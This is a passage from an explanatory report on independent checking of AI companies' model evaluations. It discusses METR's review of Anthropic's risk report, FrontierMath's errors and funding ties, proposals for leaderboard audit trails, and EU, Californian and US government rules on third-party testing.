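Anthropic did not use the veto, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. This was a useful protection because people would have asked why if the review had never appeared. But a veto can influence a review even when nobody uses it. A reviewer may soften a criticism to make publication more likely, and readers cannot see this. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also needed OpenAI's approval.

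METR handled Anthropic's corrections well. It shared a draft list of objections in March, and by late April it had written two versions of its review. The first assessed the risk report as it stood, and the second assumed Anthropic would make the changes METR expected. An appendix lists the objections METR dropped from the second version, so readers can see how the expected corrections changed its assessment.

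METR formally began its review on 6 March, about a month after Opus 4.6 went on sale, and sent Anthropic its final versions on 27 April. A review on that schedule can improve the next risk report but comes too late to stop a release.

### Errors and conflicts of interest among checkers

Independent checkers make mistakes too. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of FrontierMath's 350 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models' scores rose after the corrections, while their ranking stayed similar. Epoch AI had therefore underestimated the models it tested, probably including o3. The errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 25% and 10%, since OpenAI had used an early edition of the same benchmark.

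Epoch AI also depended on OpenAI, whose model it was checking. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI planned to withhold. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

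Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have told them more and had not made OpenAI's access and ownership clear.

Epoch AI published a score for o3 that was less than half of what its funder had announced. This is good evidence of independence in this case, but it can't rule out subtler effects of funding, such as influence on which models a checker tests first or how long it waits to publish.

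*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside organisations should run every benchmark that a company reports at a launch. It also proposes that none of these organisations should depend on any single funder or give AI companies seats on their boards. Outside testing would remove most opportunities to choose a favourable setting, provided that the outside organisation fixed the settings itself and published every result. If a company could commission tests from several organisations and announce only one, it could still select the best run.

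### Audit trails for leaderboards and internal tests

Companies also report scores on tests that no outsider can run. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 73.1% on a coding test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for the previous model. OpenAI gave no scores for rival models and did not describe how it chose or checked the tasks. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor have also published results from internal tests. Outsiders have neither the tasks nor the outputs, so they can read only what the company chooses to publish.

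Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the second score for any cleaner subset and state how people reviewed the tasks, which ones they removed, and what unstated requirements the automatic tests contain. It would also describe precautions against models having seen the answers. Ganhotra wants the same standard for internal tests.

The proposal would expose many changes to the task set and some faults in the grader. It would expose fewer changes to the other parts of the criterion, because a company could supply the whole trail and still choose the scaffold, the number of attempts or the threshold after seeing the results. A trail that also recorded the test conditions, every run and the date of each decision would expose most of those choices too.

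A company that wants to keep its internal tasks secret could still give them to an outside organisation, as *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests, and have it test rival models too. The organisation would need to examine the tasks as well as run them. Otherwise it might accurately report scores on a test that the company had designed around its own model's strengths.

### Legal requirements and government testers

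The rules now in force require more disclosure than outside checking. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than most. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators, in addition to their own staff, test models that could cause large-scale harm. A developer can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one.

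California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new frontier model, and to state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no such evaluators can comply by saying so. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

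California has since begun to prepare for outside audits. In September 2026 its governor signed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A registry helps developers find an auditor, but does not by itself require them to hire one. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's report *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

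The advocacy group Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work like financial accounting firms, as it explains in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Companies usually pay the accountants who audit them, and the same arrangement would give an AI auditor that hopes to keep a client a reason to accept a generous reading of a threshold.

Government institutes can sometimes test models before release. In a federal order, the US government asks companies to give it previews of powerful new models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the voluntary testing framework was ready in August 2026, but that the White House had still not published it in September. As long as the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell which results would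 count as a failure, or whether the government changed that standard after testing a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

Government testers may also face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. It has no model to sell, but an administration that wants a company's model released quickly or held back has an interest in what the center finds. Publishing the criteria before each test would make it easier to notice if that interest had affected a verdict.
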